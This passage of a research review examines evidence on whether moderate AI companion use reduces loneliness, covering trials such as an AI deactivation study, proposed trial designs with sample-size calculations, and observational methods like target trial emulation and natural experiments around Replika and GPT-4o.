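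This is the project's only comparison between different amounts of use (about 20 conversations against one), and the only one that wasn't randomised. Participants in both trials came from the same recruitment pool, but people who sign up for a month of daily tasks may differ from those who sign up for two sessions. The researchers adjusted for health at the start and say that the comparison isn't causal.

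### Taking AI away

The other trials gave people a chatbot, whereas a deactivation experiment randomly assigns existing users to stop, which tests AI as people already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants, 306 of them for two weeks and 319 for one day. (Dora Zhao is not the alcohol researcher of that name.) A browser extension blocked the main AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

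Compared with the one-day group, people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 SD (p = 0.028). They also met others in person more often and felt better supported. Some described asking relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have asked ChatGPT for, such as a recipe or ideas for work. Their emotional state, general wellbeing and time spent working did not change significantly.

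A fall of 0.10 SD is small, and the p-value implies a range of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD. The participants knew which group they were in, so some may have expected to feel more sociable and answered accordingly. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%). If mostly less lonely people left the one-day group, the two-week group would look better than it should. The researchers used two methods to allow for dropouts, with similar results, but neither method can correct for reasons for leaving that the researchers didn't measure.

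The difference was still there two weeks after people could use AI again, at 0.16 SD among the 442 who answered a further survey. Those who had stopped for longer also reported using AI less, so the later result may reflect continuing low use, although the account data didn't confirm that use differed between the groups.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether heavy users gained more from stopping. If moderate use helped people and heavy use harmed them, stopping should make heavy users less lonely and moderate users lonelier. The estimated difference by daily use was almost exactly zero (0.002 SD). On its face this counts against a J, but the test has several weaknesses:

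- Nobody used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day, so the lightest users are missing.
- Daily use came from people's own estimates, and errors in those tend to hide differences between light and heavy users.
- The estimate's p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.09 SD either way, nearly as large as the average effect of stopping.

People who had been using ChatGPT for more months or years gained more from stopping (p = 0.021), possibly because they had built AI further into their daily routines. But the trial didn't randomise when people started using ChatGPT, so early users may benefit more from a break for other reasons.

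Most importantly, the trial did not study companionship. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, a fifth had never used it socially, and relationships and personal reflection made up 3% of conversation topics. The result suggests that AI can displace human contact even when people use it for work. Someone whose only regular conversation is with a companion app might respond very differently to two weeks without it.

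### The trials side by side

| Trial | Assigned | Comparison | Length | Result | Bearing on moderate companionship use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, single session | Activity | Another person, YouTube or doing nothing | 15 minutes | Loneliness fell about as much as with a person | Supports brief relief |
| The same, week-long | Daily companion chats | A short daily survey | 7 days | Companion reduced loneliness over the week | Supports repeated relief, not a lasting change |
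| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika, 10 minutes a day | Word games | 21 days | No significant effect on loneliness or social health | Tests the left arm, but could miss a modest effect |
| Li and colleagues | Daily texts with a supportive chatbot | A human peer or a journal | 2 weeks | Peer reduced loneliness; chatbot did no better than journal | Tests the left arm and finds no benefit for loneliness |
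| Ho and colleagues | Order of two activities | ChatGPT as a friend or a journal | 5 days each | Slightly lower self-esteem after ChatGPT | Very small, with many outcomes |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | A wellbeing app | No app | Several weeks | Small gains in calm and belonging | Supports a coaching app more than a companion |
| French experiment described by Osmonbekov | Personal chatbot conversations | Normal life | 28 days | More loneliness, lower life satisfaction | Counts against the left arm if assignment was random; size unknown |
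| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text, and topic | Other formats and topics | 28 days | No significant effect of either; people who chose more minutes did worse | No group without a chatbot, and the dose was chosen |
| *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* | Warmth, topic and memory | Other settings of the same AI | 4 weeks | Liking peaked at moderate warmth; no detectable effect of warmth on health | Tests a different kind of dose |
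| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI | One day without AI | 2 weeks | Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD; general wellbeing unchanged | Mostly work use, with no very light users |

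## How to design a trial of moderate companionship use

No trial has followed people for months to compare light companionship use with none. A good test needs two trials, one for people who don't use AI for company and one for people who already use it heavily. In the proposal below, 20 minutes a day counts as moderate. Researchers could reasonably choose another figure, as long as they fix it before collecting data.

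### The exact question

An estimand is the exact causal quantity a study is meant to estimate. Training material from ICH, the body that harmonises rules for drug trials across countries, explains it as what the outcomes would be in the same patients under each of the treatments compared. "Is moderate use good for people?" isn't an estimand, because it doesn't specify the people, the alternative, the outcome or the date. The two trials could specify them like this:

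| | New users | Existing users |
|---|---|---|
| People | Adults who often feel lonely and haven't used AI for company in the past six months | Adults who spend more than an hour a day with an AI companion |
| Groups | No access, or up to 20 minutes a day | No access, up to 20 minutes a day, or unrestricted use |
| Main outcome | Loneliness after six months | Loneliness after eight weeks |
| People who break the rules | Stay in their assigned group | Stay in their assigned group |

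If moderate use mainly helps lonely people, recruiting only them would let the new-user trial detect the benefit with fewer participants. Recruiting from the general public would suit advice meant for everyone, but the average benefit would be smaller. For example, if one person in five is lonely, and moderate use helps lonely people by 0.20 SD and does nothing for the rest, the average benefit is only 0.04 SD. Detecting that takes about six times as many people as detecting 0.10 SD. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, a Japanese trial, accepted only people aged 65 or over who lived alone and scored at least 6 on a loneliness scale from 3 to 12. Some people who join during a bad month will feel better later whatever they do, but this happens in both groups, so it doesn't distort the comparison.

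Non-users are harder to find than one might expect. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues found that a third of their British participants had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general assistants such as ChatGPT. The new-user trial should therefore screen people by what they use AI for rather than by which apps they have. Both groups should keep their usual assistants for work and study. Otherwise the no-access group would lose a work tool as well as a companion, and the trial couldn't separate the two effects.

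With only a daily limit, participants may use the companion very little, since people in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged barely more than the required five minutes a day. Researchers should therefore ask the companion group to chat for at least ten minutes on five days a week, and set the app to close after 20 minutes.

The estimand also has to cover people who stop using the companion or find another one. In its guidance, the FDA, the US drug regulator, calls these "intercurrent events" and asks researchers to decide in advance how to treat them. Researchers could analyze everyone in their assigned group, which estimates the effect of offering a companion with a limit, or they could estimate what would have happened if everyone had followed the rules. The first makes the better main analysis because it is closer to the effect of public advice, which many people follow only loosely.

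### Starting is not the reverse of stopping

A trial that takes companions away from existing users can mislead researchers about the effects of starting to use one. Suppose a man lets his friendships lapse during a year with an AI companion. If a trial then takes the companion away for eight weeks, he has neither the companion nor the friends, and he becomes lonelier. The companion would seem to have been helping him, even though taking it up made him lonely. Existing users also liked their companions enough to keep them, so they may benefit more than a newcomer would.

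For these reasons, non-users can learn whether to start only from the new-user trial, and heavy users can learn whether to cut down or stop only from the existing-user trial. The new-user trial may soon become harder to run. Zhao and colleagues expect that as non-users become rarer, researchers will have to rely more on trials that take AI away.

A smartphone trial provides a model for the three groups of existing users. In *Finding the "sweet spot" of smartphone use*, Brailovskaia, Delveaux and colleagues (2022) assigned 200 people in Germany to give up their phones for a week, 226 to use them for an hour less each day, and 193 to carry on as usual. Depressive symptoms fell and life satisfaction rose in the first two groups, and most effects were larger and lasted longer in the group that only cut down.

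The researchers suggest that there may be a "sweet spot" of use, but their design can't locate one. Everyone in the second group cut down by an hour, so someone who started at five hours a day still used their phone for four. The restrictions lasted only a week, and Ruhr University Bochum (2022) reports that the people who had cut down were still using their phones as much as 45 minutes less a day four months later. Their later advantage may show that cutting down is easier to keep up than abstaining, rather than that some phone use is better than none. A fixed limit of 20 minutes for eight weeks would be a better test of moderate use.

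The limit must also be well below what participants already use. Someone who chats for 15 minutes a day won't notice a 20-minute limit, so a trial of such people would show no difference between limited and unrestricted use. The existing-user trial therefore recruits people who spend more than an hour a day chatting.

### Why nobody is assigned to heavy use

The most direct test of a J-shaped link would take people who have never used an AI companion and assign some of them to use one for three hours a day. An ethics committee would have good reason to refuse, because researchers suspect that heavy use does harm and the participants would have little to gain from it. The result also might not apply to heavy use outside the trial, since people who are paid to chat for three hours do it for different reasons than people who can't stop.

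Letting heavy users continue as usual avoids this problem, because nobody is asked to use more than they already do. The comparison is still fair, since all three groups consist of heavy users and those who have to cut down are chosen at random. But the trial can't show how heavy use would affect someone who wouldn't choose it.

Taking a companion away has risks, especially for someone who relies on it in a crisis. Participants need to be able to resume using it without leaving the study, and staff should check on anyone whose depression score rises sharply. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button that ended a session and alerted the researchers, and they provided support material every week and at the end.

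### The choice of comparison

Freedland, King and colleagues (2019), in *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions*, report the advice of an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health. The panel concluded that the best comparison is the one that serves the trial's main purpose, and that arguments over comparisons are often really arguments over purpose. The panel calls the amount that people in the comparison group improve "formidability". The more they improve, the harder it is for the treatment to do better.

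The experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* show how much this matters. The table combines the 15-minute experiment from 2023 with a later one that randomly assigned 1,381 people to a companion, a general assistant that gave no emotional responses, or a chatbot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness is measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Comparison | Change with the companion | Change with the comparison | Companion's advantage |
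|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting alone doing nothing | −6.8 | +4.9 | 11.7 |
| Very limited chatbot | −8.7 | +0.5 | 9.2 |
| General AI assistant | −8.7 | −2.1 | 6.6 |
| Watching YouTube | −6.8 | −3.1 | 3.7 |
| Talking to another person | −6.8 | −7.1 | −0.3 |

A company advertising the first row and a critic quoting the last would both be reporting the results accurately. The choice of comparison can also change the result over longer periods. In the Canadian student trial, the chatbot did no better than a one-sentence journal and worse than a fellow student.

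For the new-user trial, each option has something in its favour:

- **No companion, with life otherwise as usual.** This is closest to the choice a non-user actually faces. But if the companion group does better, the reason could be the daily routine and not the AI.
- **A daily journal.** Journaling also gives people a routine and a chance to put their feelings into words, so any remaining difference is more likely to come from the conversation. If journaling itself eases loneliness, though, a useful companion could look useless.
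- **Another pastime, such as word games.** This accounts for time spent on a screen, which the companion might otherwise get the blame for.
- **Regular contact with a person.** This matters most to a university or charity deciding what to pay for. A companion that does worse than a friendly student may still help someone who has no such student to talk to.

The main comparison should be with no companion, because the trial tests whether some use is better than none. If there is enough money, a third group that keeps a journal would show whether the AI adds anything beyond a daily routine. The groups also need the same surveys on the same days. In the week-long companion experiment, loneliness fell even among people who only filled in a short survey, possibly because they found the daily questions caring.

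People may resent being assigned to no companion, so researchers can offer them access later. *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* describes the Japanese trial, which gave 36 people a talking robot immediately and 37 others the same robot after a waiting period. Once the second group has the robot, it can no longer serve as a comparison, so the wait must last as long as the period over which researchers want to measure the effect, which here is six months.

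### What to measure, and when

The main outcome should be loneliness on an established questionnaire, such as the 20-question UCLA scale that Guingrich and Graziano used. A single main outcome keeps researchers from measuring several outcomes and reporting only the one that improved. Depression, time spent with other people and dependence on the companion should be secondary outcomes. A companion that made people feel less lonely while they saw less of their friends might not be good for them in the long run.

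The timing of the questionnaires matters too. In the week-long experiment, the researchers compared the survey group's daily loneliness score with the companion group's score straight after a chat. Before their chats, the companion users averaged 36.6 over the week, while the survey group's published averages were 37.1 on day 2, 35.0 on day 3 and 33.1 on day 5. These scores show no sign that the companion users were less lonely than the survey group by the time the next chat began. To measure lasting loneliness, the new trial should send its questionnaires in the morning and keep the app closed until people have answered. A few measurements just after a chat would also show whether the companion gives brief relief, even if it has no lasting effect.

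Some effects may take time to appear. Zhao and colleagues found that people who went without AI for two weeks felt more competent and more in control of their lives, but only in the survey two weeks after the break ended. The new-user trial could measure outcomes after one, three and six months, and again three months after access ends.

Dependence is the hardest outcome to measure. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared existing scales of AI dependence with young adults' own accounts of their dependence, and the two didn't match well. How often people turned to a chatbot, and how their use had changed, seemed to be better signs of dependence than session length. People without a companion can't become dependent on one, so this outcome is mainly useful for comparing limited and unrestricted users.

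Trials can supplement self-reports with measures of behavior. Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end of the study, and 44% did. Four weeks after their trial, Guingrich and Graziano checked whether people were still doing their assigned activity, either using Replika or playing word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika.

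### How many people

Zhao and colleagues designed their trial to detect an effect of 0.3 SD and found one of about 0.10. The next trial should be designed to detect the smaller effect. On the eight-question loneliness scale that Fang and colleagues used, 0.10 SD is about equal to six people in ten changing one answer by one step. That is a small benefit per person, but millions of people use these products.

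The usual formula for comparing two equal groups is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² ÷ effect²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms. The 0.842 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For an effect of 0.10 SD, the trial needs about 1,570 people per group. It needs four times as many if the effect is half that size.

Asking people how lonely they are at the start greatly reduces the number of people the trial needs. If the correlation between starting and final scores is 0.8, the starting scores account for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in the final ones. Researchers can adjust for that part, so they need only 0.36 × 1,570, or about 565 people per group. A correlation of 0.8 is realistic over short periods, since starting loneliness strongly predicted final loneliness in the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues (a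 coefficient of 0.88). The correlation will probably be weaker after six months. If it were 0.6, the trial would need about 1,000 people per group.

To show a J-shaped link, the existing-user trial must find that limited users do better than both people with no access and unrestricted users. If each comparison has 80% power, the chance of finding both differences is about 69%. It would be 64% if the comparisons were independent, but they share the same group of limited users. Raising the chance to 80% requires about 88% power for each comparison, which takes about 705 people per group instead of 565.

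### When people don't do as they are assigned

These numbers are right only if everyone follows the rules, which won't happen. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, only 81% of the people in the two-week group who finished fully complied, despite the browser block and the offer of $80 for staying off AI. A browser extension also can't block a companion app on a phone, so the new trials would need phone records and questions about other chatbots.

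Suppose that moderate use of a companion reduces loneliness by 0.10 SD. In the companion group, 80% of people use the companion moderately and the rest never open it. In the no-access group, 10% find another companion and use it just as much. The groups then differ by only 70 percentage points in how many people use a companion, so the difference in loneliness shrinks to 0.07 SD.

An intention-to-treat analysis keeps everyone in their assigned group, including those who broke the rules, and gives the 0.07 as the effect of offering lonely people a companion with a limit. Dropping the rule-breakers would undo the random assignment, because people who follow instructions tend to differ from those who don't, as in the Coronary Drug Project.

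Researchers can then use the assignment as an instrument, in the same way that geneticists use gene variants. They divide the difference in loneliness by the difference in use:

0.07 ÷ 0.70 = 0.10 SD

This estimates the effect of actual use, but only for people whose use depended on their assignment, not for those who would never open the app or would find a companion anyway. It assumes that nobody does the opposite of what they are assigned, and that the assignment affects loneliness only through use. The second assumption fails if people become unhappy simply because they didn't get the companion they signed up for.

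Researchers could also divide the difference in wellbeing by the difference in minutes, but that would give a single slope, which can't reveal a J. The genetic slopes for alcohol had the same limitation. With the three groups of existing users, researchers can at least estimate the change from no use to moderate use separately from the change from moderate to heavy use.

The instrument can correct the estimate but not restore the lost precision. To detect 0.07 SD instead of 0.10, the new-user trial needs about 1,150 people per group instead of 565. If a fifth of participants also drop out, it has to recruit about 2,900 in total. On the same assumptions, the existing-user trial has to recruit about 5,400. Both trials are large, but together they need fewer people than the 12,365 in the French experiment.

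### Other things that go wrong

Unequal dropout can make a companion appear to increase loneliness when it has no effect. Suppose a trial has two groups of 500, and half of each group are lonely and score 60 on a loneliness scale, while the other half are contented and score 40. If 100 of the lonely people in the no-access group leave because they had hoped for a companion, the average among those who remain in that group falls from 50 to 47.5, while the companion group's average stays at 50.

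Unequal dropout between groups is the usual warning sign of bias, but groups can also lose equal numbers of different kinds of people, so researchers should compare the starting scores of those who left each group. *Clinician's Guide to Evaluating and Developing eHealth Interventions for Mental Health* recommends estimating missing answers from the data people did provide, instead of excluding those people or reusing their last answer. This works only if the recorded data explain why people left, so preventing dropout is better.

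It helps to pay people for answering surveys whether or not they followed the rules, and to pay every group the same. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group $5.71, which may be one reason more of the one-day group left. Kirk and colleagues let people miss one session a week. Of those who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end, with no difference between groups.

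Participants know whether they have a companion, so they may guess the hypothesis and give the answers they think the researchers want. The flyer for the Japanese trial invited people to have daily conversations with a robot and didn't emphasise loneliness. Zhao and colleagues asked their comparison group to give up AI for one day, so that both groups had a break. Researchers could similarly present the new trials as studies of daily habits and ask about sleep and exercise as well. At the end, they should ask participants what they thought the study was about, and be suspicious of any benefit that appears only among those who guessed correctly.

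A company can replace the model behind its companion during a trial, changing the companion's personality overnight. The trial then tests a mixture of two products, although the groups remain comparable. A sudden change in how long people chat or how much they like the companion would suggest that this has happened. Kirk and colleagues avoided the problem by running an open-weight model themselves, so nobody else could alter it. But a frozen model goes out of date. When they tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the newer ones behaved more like someone seeking a relationship. A sensible compromise is to freeze a recent model for the trial and report exactly how it behaved.

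If moderate use makes the lonelier half of participants 0.10 SD less lonely and the other half 0.10 SD more lonely, the effects cancel out and the average is zero. Researchers can detect this only by comparing the effects in the two halves, and they should specify that comparison in advance so that they don't search the results for a group that happened to benefit. The planned sample would give them an 80% chance of detecting this 0.20 SD gap, but detecting a gap of 0.10 SD with the same probability would take four times as many people.

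Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a spouse would probably refuse. Researchers should record how many people decline to join a trial and how much those people use their companions, because the result may not apply to the most attached users.

### Results that would count for and against a benefit

Researchers should publish their rules for interpreting the results before anyone joins. Suppose they decide that 0.10 SD is the smallest benefit that matters. With the planned number of participants, the estimated effect of actual use would have a margin of error of about ±0.07 SD. Some possible results of the new-user trial are below. Positive numbers mean less loneliness after six months.

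| Estimate (95% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0.12 (0.05 to 0.19) | Moderate use reduces loneliness |
| 0.05 (−0.02 to 0.12) | Undecided |
| 0.01 (−0.06 to 0.08) | Any benefit is too small to matter |
| −0.10 (−0.17 to −0.03) | Moderate use increases loneliness |

The interval in the third row rules out a benefit of 0.10 SD, so this result is more informative than a mere failure to detect an effect. If moderate use has no effect, a trial of this size has about an 80% chance of ruling out a benefit that large.

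Even the first result would need further checks. If people also saw less of their friends or became more depressed, researchers shouldn't call it an overall benefit. If the journal group improved just as much, the improvement may have come from the daily routine. And if loneliness fell only right after each chat, the trial would confirm the relief that short experiments already found, but wouldn't show a lasting effect.

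The existing-user trial has more possible outcomes:

- If limited users are less lonely than both other groups, heavy users have a J-shaped curve and should cut down without stopping.
- If people with no access are the least lonely and unrestricted users the most, less is better and there is no J.
- If limited users and people with no access do equally well, and both do better than unrestricted users, heavy use is harmful and moderate use makes no difference. To claim that two groups do equally well, researchers have to rule out a difference of 0.10 SD between them.
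- If unrestricted users are the least lonely, a daily limit takes away something that was helping them, at least over eight weeks.

The first outcome would still not be a reason for non-users to start. If the new-user trial found no benefit, the most likely explanation for that outcome would be that people used to a companion find it hard to go without one completely.

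## What to do when random assignment is not possible

The two trials proposed in the last section would have to recruit about 8,300 people between them, and nobody may ever pay for them. Researchers can still learn from people who start using AI companions, give them up or lose access to them outside a trial. Each of the designs below replaces the coin toss with an assumption, and each has a check that can show when the assumption fails. (Mendelian randomisation is no help here, because nobody has found a gene variant that affects chatbot use the way ALDH2 affects drinking.)

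### Imitating a trial in existing records

In target trial emulation, researchers write down the randomised trial they would like to run, then imitate each part of it with existing data. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026) explain why this helps in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*. In a trial, a person qualifies, joins a group and begins follow-up on the same day, called time zero. When researchers use records, they have to choose these dates afterwards, and often choose badly. Hansford and colleagues cite a review of 200 observational drug studies, more than 75% of which had at least one avoidable bias of this kind.

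For AI companionship, the two steps could look like this:

| | The trial | The imitation |
|---|---|---|
| People | Lonely adults who haven't used AI for company in six months | The same, checked against six months of phone logs |
| Groups | A companion or no companion | People who start using a companion, and people who start something similar |
| Time zero | The day of the coin toss | The day each person first opens the new app |
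| What makes the groups alike | The coin toss | Adjustment for loneliness, age, income and so on, measured before time zero |
| Outcome | Loneliness after six months | The same, including people who have quit |

Following people from their first day removes the quitter problem. Suppose 100 lonely people start using a companion, another 100 start using a meditation app, and neither app affects anyone's wellbeing. After six months both groups average 5.2 out of 10. But 40 of the companion users have quit, and they average 4, while the 60 who stayed average 6. In a survey taken that day, the 60 current users would average 6 and the 140 non-users, who include the quitters and the meditation group, would average 4.9, an apparent benefit of 1.1 points. In the emulation the quitters still count as people who started a companion, so both groups average 5.2 and the comparison correctly shows no effect.

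Studying established users can give misleading results, as research on hormone therapy shows. In one observational study, women taking hormones had less coronary heart disease than other women, but a later randomised trial found more heart disease among women assigned to start them. The observational study had included women who were already taking hormones, so it tended to miss those who had problems early and stopped. When other researchers used the same data to compare women who had just started with women who hadn't, they found an increase similar to the trial's. The Character.AI surveys by Zhang and colleagues have the same weakness as the first hormone study because they included only established users.

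Researchers can compare people who start using an AI companion with people who start using a meditation or dating app in the same week. People rarely download a companion for no reason. Someone who does may have just moved to a new city or lost a partner, and most non-users haven't. People who start using one of the other apps are more likely to be in a similar position. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* calls this an "active comparator" design and distinguishes it from comparing new users with non-users. It tests whether a companion is better than, say, a meditation app, not whether it is better than nothing. Researchers could run both comparisons and see whether the results agree.

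Moderate use is harder to study this way, because nobody can tell on the first day who will be a moderate user. If researchers sort people by their average use over the six months, someone who goes from 15 minutes to three hours a day after a break-up counts as a heavy user, and the moderate group fills up with people whose lives went reasonably well. Sorting people by what happens later can badly distort a result. In one study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, a naive analysis gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, which suggests a large benefit. An analysis designed like a trial gave 1.12, with an interval of 0.96 to 1.28.

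Researchers can put two copies of each new user into the data. The first copy follows the rule "at most 20 minutes a day", and the second follows the rule "more than an hour a day by the end of the first month". Researchers drop a copy when the person breaks its rule. People who break a rule differ from those who keep it, so researchers give extra weight to the remaining people who most resemble those they dropped. For example, if half of the loneliest users go over 20 minutes, each one who stays within the limit counts twice. This works only if the data include the reasons people broke the rule, such as a break-up.

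*Sustained Hypothetical Interventions on Midlife Alcohol Consumption* (Yang, Hodge and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to repeated surveys of 10,118 Australian women, aged about 50 at the start. It estimated how many would have died over 20 years if all of them had kept to a certain level of drinking. The table compares each level with the women's actual drinking.

| If every woman drank | Relative risk of death (95% interval) |
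|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.14 (0.75 to 1.53) |
| 10 to 20 g a day | 0.83 (0.68 to 0.98) |
| 20 to 30 g a day | 0.82 (0.63 to 1.02) |
| More than 30 g a day | 1.13 (0.83 to 1.42) |

The J remains, though Yang and colleagues describe it as less prominent than in their ordinary analysis. But the first questionnaire didn't separate lifelong abstainers from former drinkers, and specifying a target trial can't supply that missing history, so sick quitters may still be counted among the abstainers. The women had also been drinking for decades, so they weren't new users. The top row is partly a guess, because about 83% of the women would have had to change their drinking to abstain.

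Emulation also can't remove confounding by anything the researchers didn't measure. A good way to check for such confounding is to emulate a trial whose result is already known. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference in loneliness between Replika users and word-game players after 21 days. If phone records showed that people who took up Replika did far worse after three weeks than people who took up Wordle, the two groups probably differed to begin with.

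### When a government or company takes AI away

In a natural experiment, an event outside people's control changes access to AI for some people and not others. Suppose a country bans companion apps, and users' average loneliness rises from 40 to 46. In a neighbouring country without a ban, it rises from 42 to 44 over the same months. The estimated effect of the ban is 6 − 2 = 4 points. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes that loneliness would have risen equally in both countries without the ban. Researchers can check whether loneliness followed the same trend in both countries before the ban, or repeat the calculation as if the ban had happened a year earlier, which should show no effect.

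A real case occurred in Italy in spring 2023, when an order from the data protection authority left the country without ChatGPT for about four weeks. Researchers have used this to study programmers, but apparently not wellbeing. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports a sizeable but short-lived fall in output, which ended as people found ways round the block. *Beyond Code* (2025) puts the immediate fall in productivity at 8.7%, while *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) finds no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of work. Workarounds make such estimates too small. If a quarter of users in the invented country kept their access, the effect on those who lost it would be 4 ÷ 0.75, or 5.3 points.

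Service outages are usually too short to change how lonely anyone is. They are more useful for studying dependence, which is why *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) had knowledge workers keep diaries during four days without AI chatbots.

The best-known event involving AI companions came in February 2023, when Replika removed erotic role-play without warning. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that negative posts in Replika forums rose from about 23 a day to 141. There was no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update, so the removal almost certainly changed the mood of the forums. Its effect on the average user is less clear. Positive posts also rose, from 24 a day to 60, because far more people were posting. The forums could have become gloomier mainly because upset users came to complain,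 although some were in real distress and moderators posted links to suicide hotlines.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 such events and analysed 19 of them, using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments. When an event began, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, suicidal thoughts by 12% and stress by 6%. The interval for suicidal thoughts narrowly includes no change. The list included events other than a complete loss of access only if people had visibly complained about them, so it is skewed towards events that caused distress.

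When people suddenly lose access to an AI model, they lose the benefits or harms of daily use, but they also react to the loss itself. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a user "in full grief mode" after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) treats that withdrawal as a natural experiment but covers only its first 48 hours, when 78% of Japanese posts and 38% of English ones expressed attachment. Distress so soon after the withdrawal isn't evidence that using the model was good for people, just as feeling terrible two days after quitting smoking isn't evidence that cigarettes are healthy.

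Longer follow-up can help to separate grief from the loss of a real benefit, since grief should fade and the loss should last. In the study by Do and colleagues, stress faded at a rate that would have brought it back to its earlier trend after about 15 days, but the data stop after 14.

Most of these events also provide little evidence about moderate use, because everyone loses access at once, whether they used the companion for ten minutes a day or five hours. Researchers could study light users separately if they could identify them, but forum posts don't record how much each person chats.

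Limits on use are more promising, and seven of the 30 events were limits. Character.AI first restricted under-18s to two hours a day and then, from 25 November 2025, barred them from open-ended chat. Researchers could compare users a few months under 18 with users a few months over, first under the cap and then under the ban. This assumes that nothing else important changes at 18. Researchers could check this by making the same comparison a year earlier, when both ages had access and there should be no gap.

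No study appears to have done this, and it would have problems. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that young people can easily sign up with a false age. The ban also followed the cap within weeks, so many teenagers subject to the cap knew the ban was coming. Two hours a day is also too much to count as moderate use. A companion app that launched in one country a year before it launched in a neighbouring one would be more useful for judging the left arm of the J, because it would show what happens when people gain access.

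### The Reddit study of Replika users

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined matching with a before-and-after comparison in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*. They identified Reddit users who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" and matched 1,984 of them with two comparison groups, 5,657 people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa and 6,770 people from general forums. They matched people on how much they posted, which words they used and how often they had expressed distress. They then compared each group's posts in the year before and the year after a start date, which for Replika users was their first post in a Replika forum.

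Replika users began to use more language about relationships with other people, but the share of their posts that expressed loneliness also rose, by 0.58 percentage points relative to the voice-assistant group and 0.44 points relative to the general group. The share that expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 0.95 and 0.61 points, respectively. Some results depended on the comparison group. In the simpler matched comparison, Replika users expressed 20% less anxiety than the voice-assistant group but about 10% more than the general group, though the difference from the general group wasn't significant.

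The matching could use only what people revealed on Reddit. Two men might have identical posting histories until one separates from his wife in March and downloads Replika in April. If his posts then become lonelier and the other man's don't, the difference would look like an effect of Replika even if the separation caused it. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such life events.

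The start date is also a problem. People may use Replika for months before they post about it, so the "before" year may include months of use. Someone who lost interest in Replika after a week would probably never write "my Replika", so the study leaves out many people who quit early. The search also began in January 2023, a month before Replika removed erotic role-play. De Freitas and colleagues counted 12,793 posts in Replika forums in January and February of that year, while Yuan and colleagues' search of the main forum found 47,923 posts over 25 months. Some of the distress Yuan and colleagues measured may therefore be a reaction to the removal.

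Another odd result is that, on the paper's own scale, loneliness language hardly changed among Replika users (0.03) but fell in both comparison groups (−0.47 and −0.30). Matching alone might cause this. To match people who sound lonely, researchers have to pick ordinary users who sounded unusually lonely that year. Some of those users were having a bad year and sound normal again the next, so a gap appears even if Replika has no effect.

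The study didn't measure how much anyone used Replika, so it can't show whether light users did better or worse than heavy ones.

### Comparing people with themselves and their siblings

Comparing people with themselves over time, as some of the repeated surveys did, works only if nothing else changes along with their use. To check this, researchers can test whether next month's chatbot use predicts this month's loneliness among people whose current use is the same. Future use can't cause present loneliness, so a clear link means that loneliness affects use or that something else affects both. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports a sign of this problem, since people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

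These comparisons need a lot of data. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* used three surveys. Its random-intercept model did not produce a usable estimate, so the study relied on the simpler cross-lagged model.

A sibling comparison removes the influence of what siblings share, including their parents, childhood home and many of their genes. It could test whether family background explains the apparent advantage of children whose mothers drank lightly in pregnancy. If it does, the advantage should disappear when researchers compare siblings whose mother drank lightly in only one of the two pregnancies.

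For AI, the assumption that siblings use companions differently for reasons unrelated to their wellbeing is often doubtful. If one sister uses Replika every night and the other never does, it may be because the first has no friends at school. Researchers can check whether the two were equally happy before either used it.

Errors in reported use also shrink the estimated effect more in sibling comparisons, because siblings tend to have similar habits. Suppose the errors are small enough that a survey of unrelated people would still show 80% of a true effect. If siblings' true use correlates at 0.6, comparing them would show only about 62% of it. A sibling study that finds no effect may therefore have missed a modest benefit.

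### Outcomes that AI use cannot change

Epidemiologists use negative controls, which are outcomes that a habit can't affect, such as deafness in the alcohol studies. For adults who use AI companions, a good negative control would be their loneliness at 14, before these products existed, ideally measured at the time. If, for example, moderate users are 0.30 SD less lonely than non-users today but were already 0.20 SD less lonely at 14, much of today's gap probably predates their AI use.

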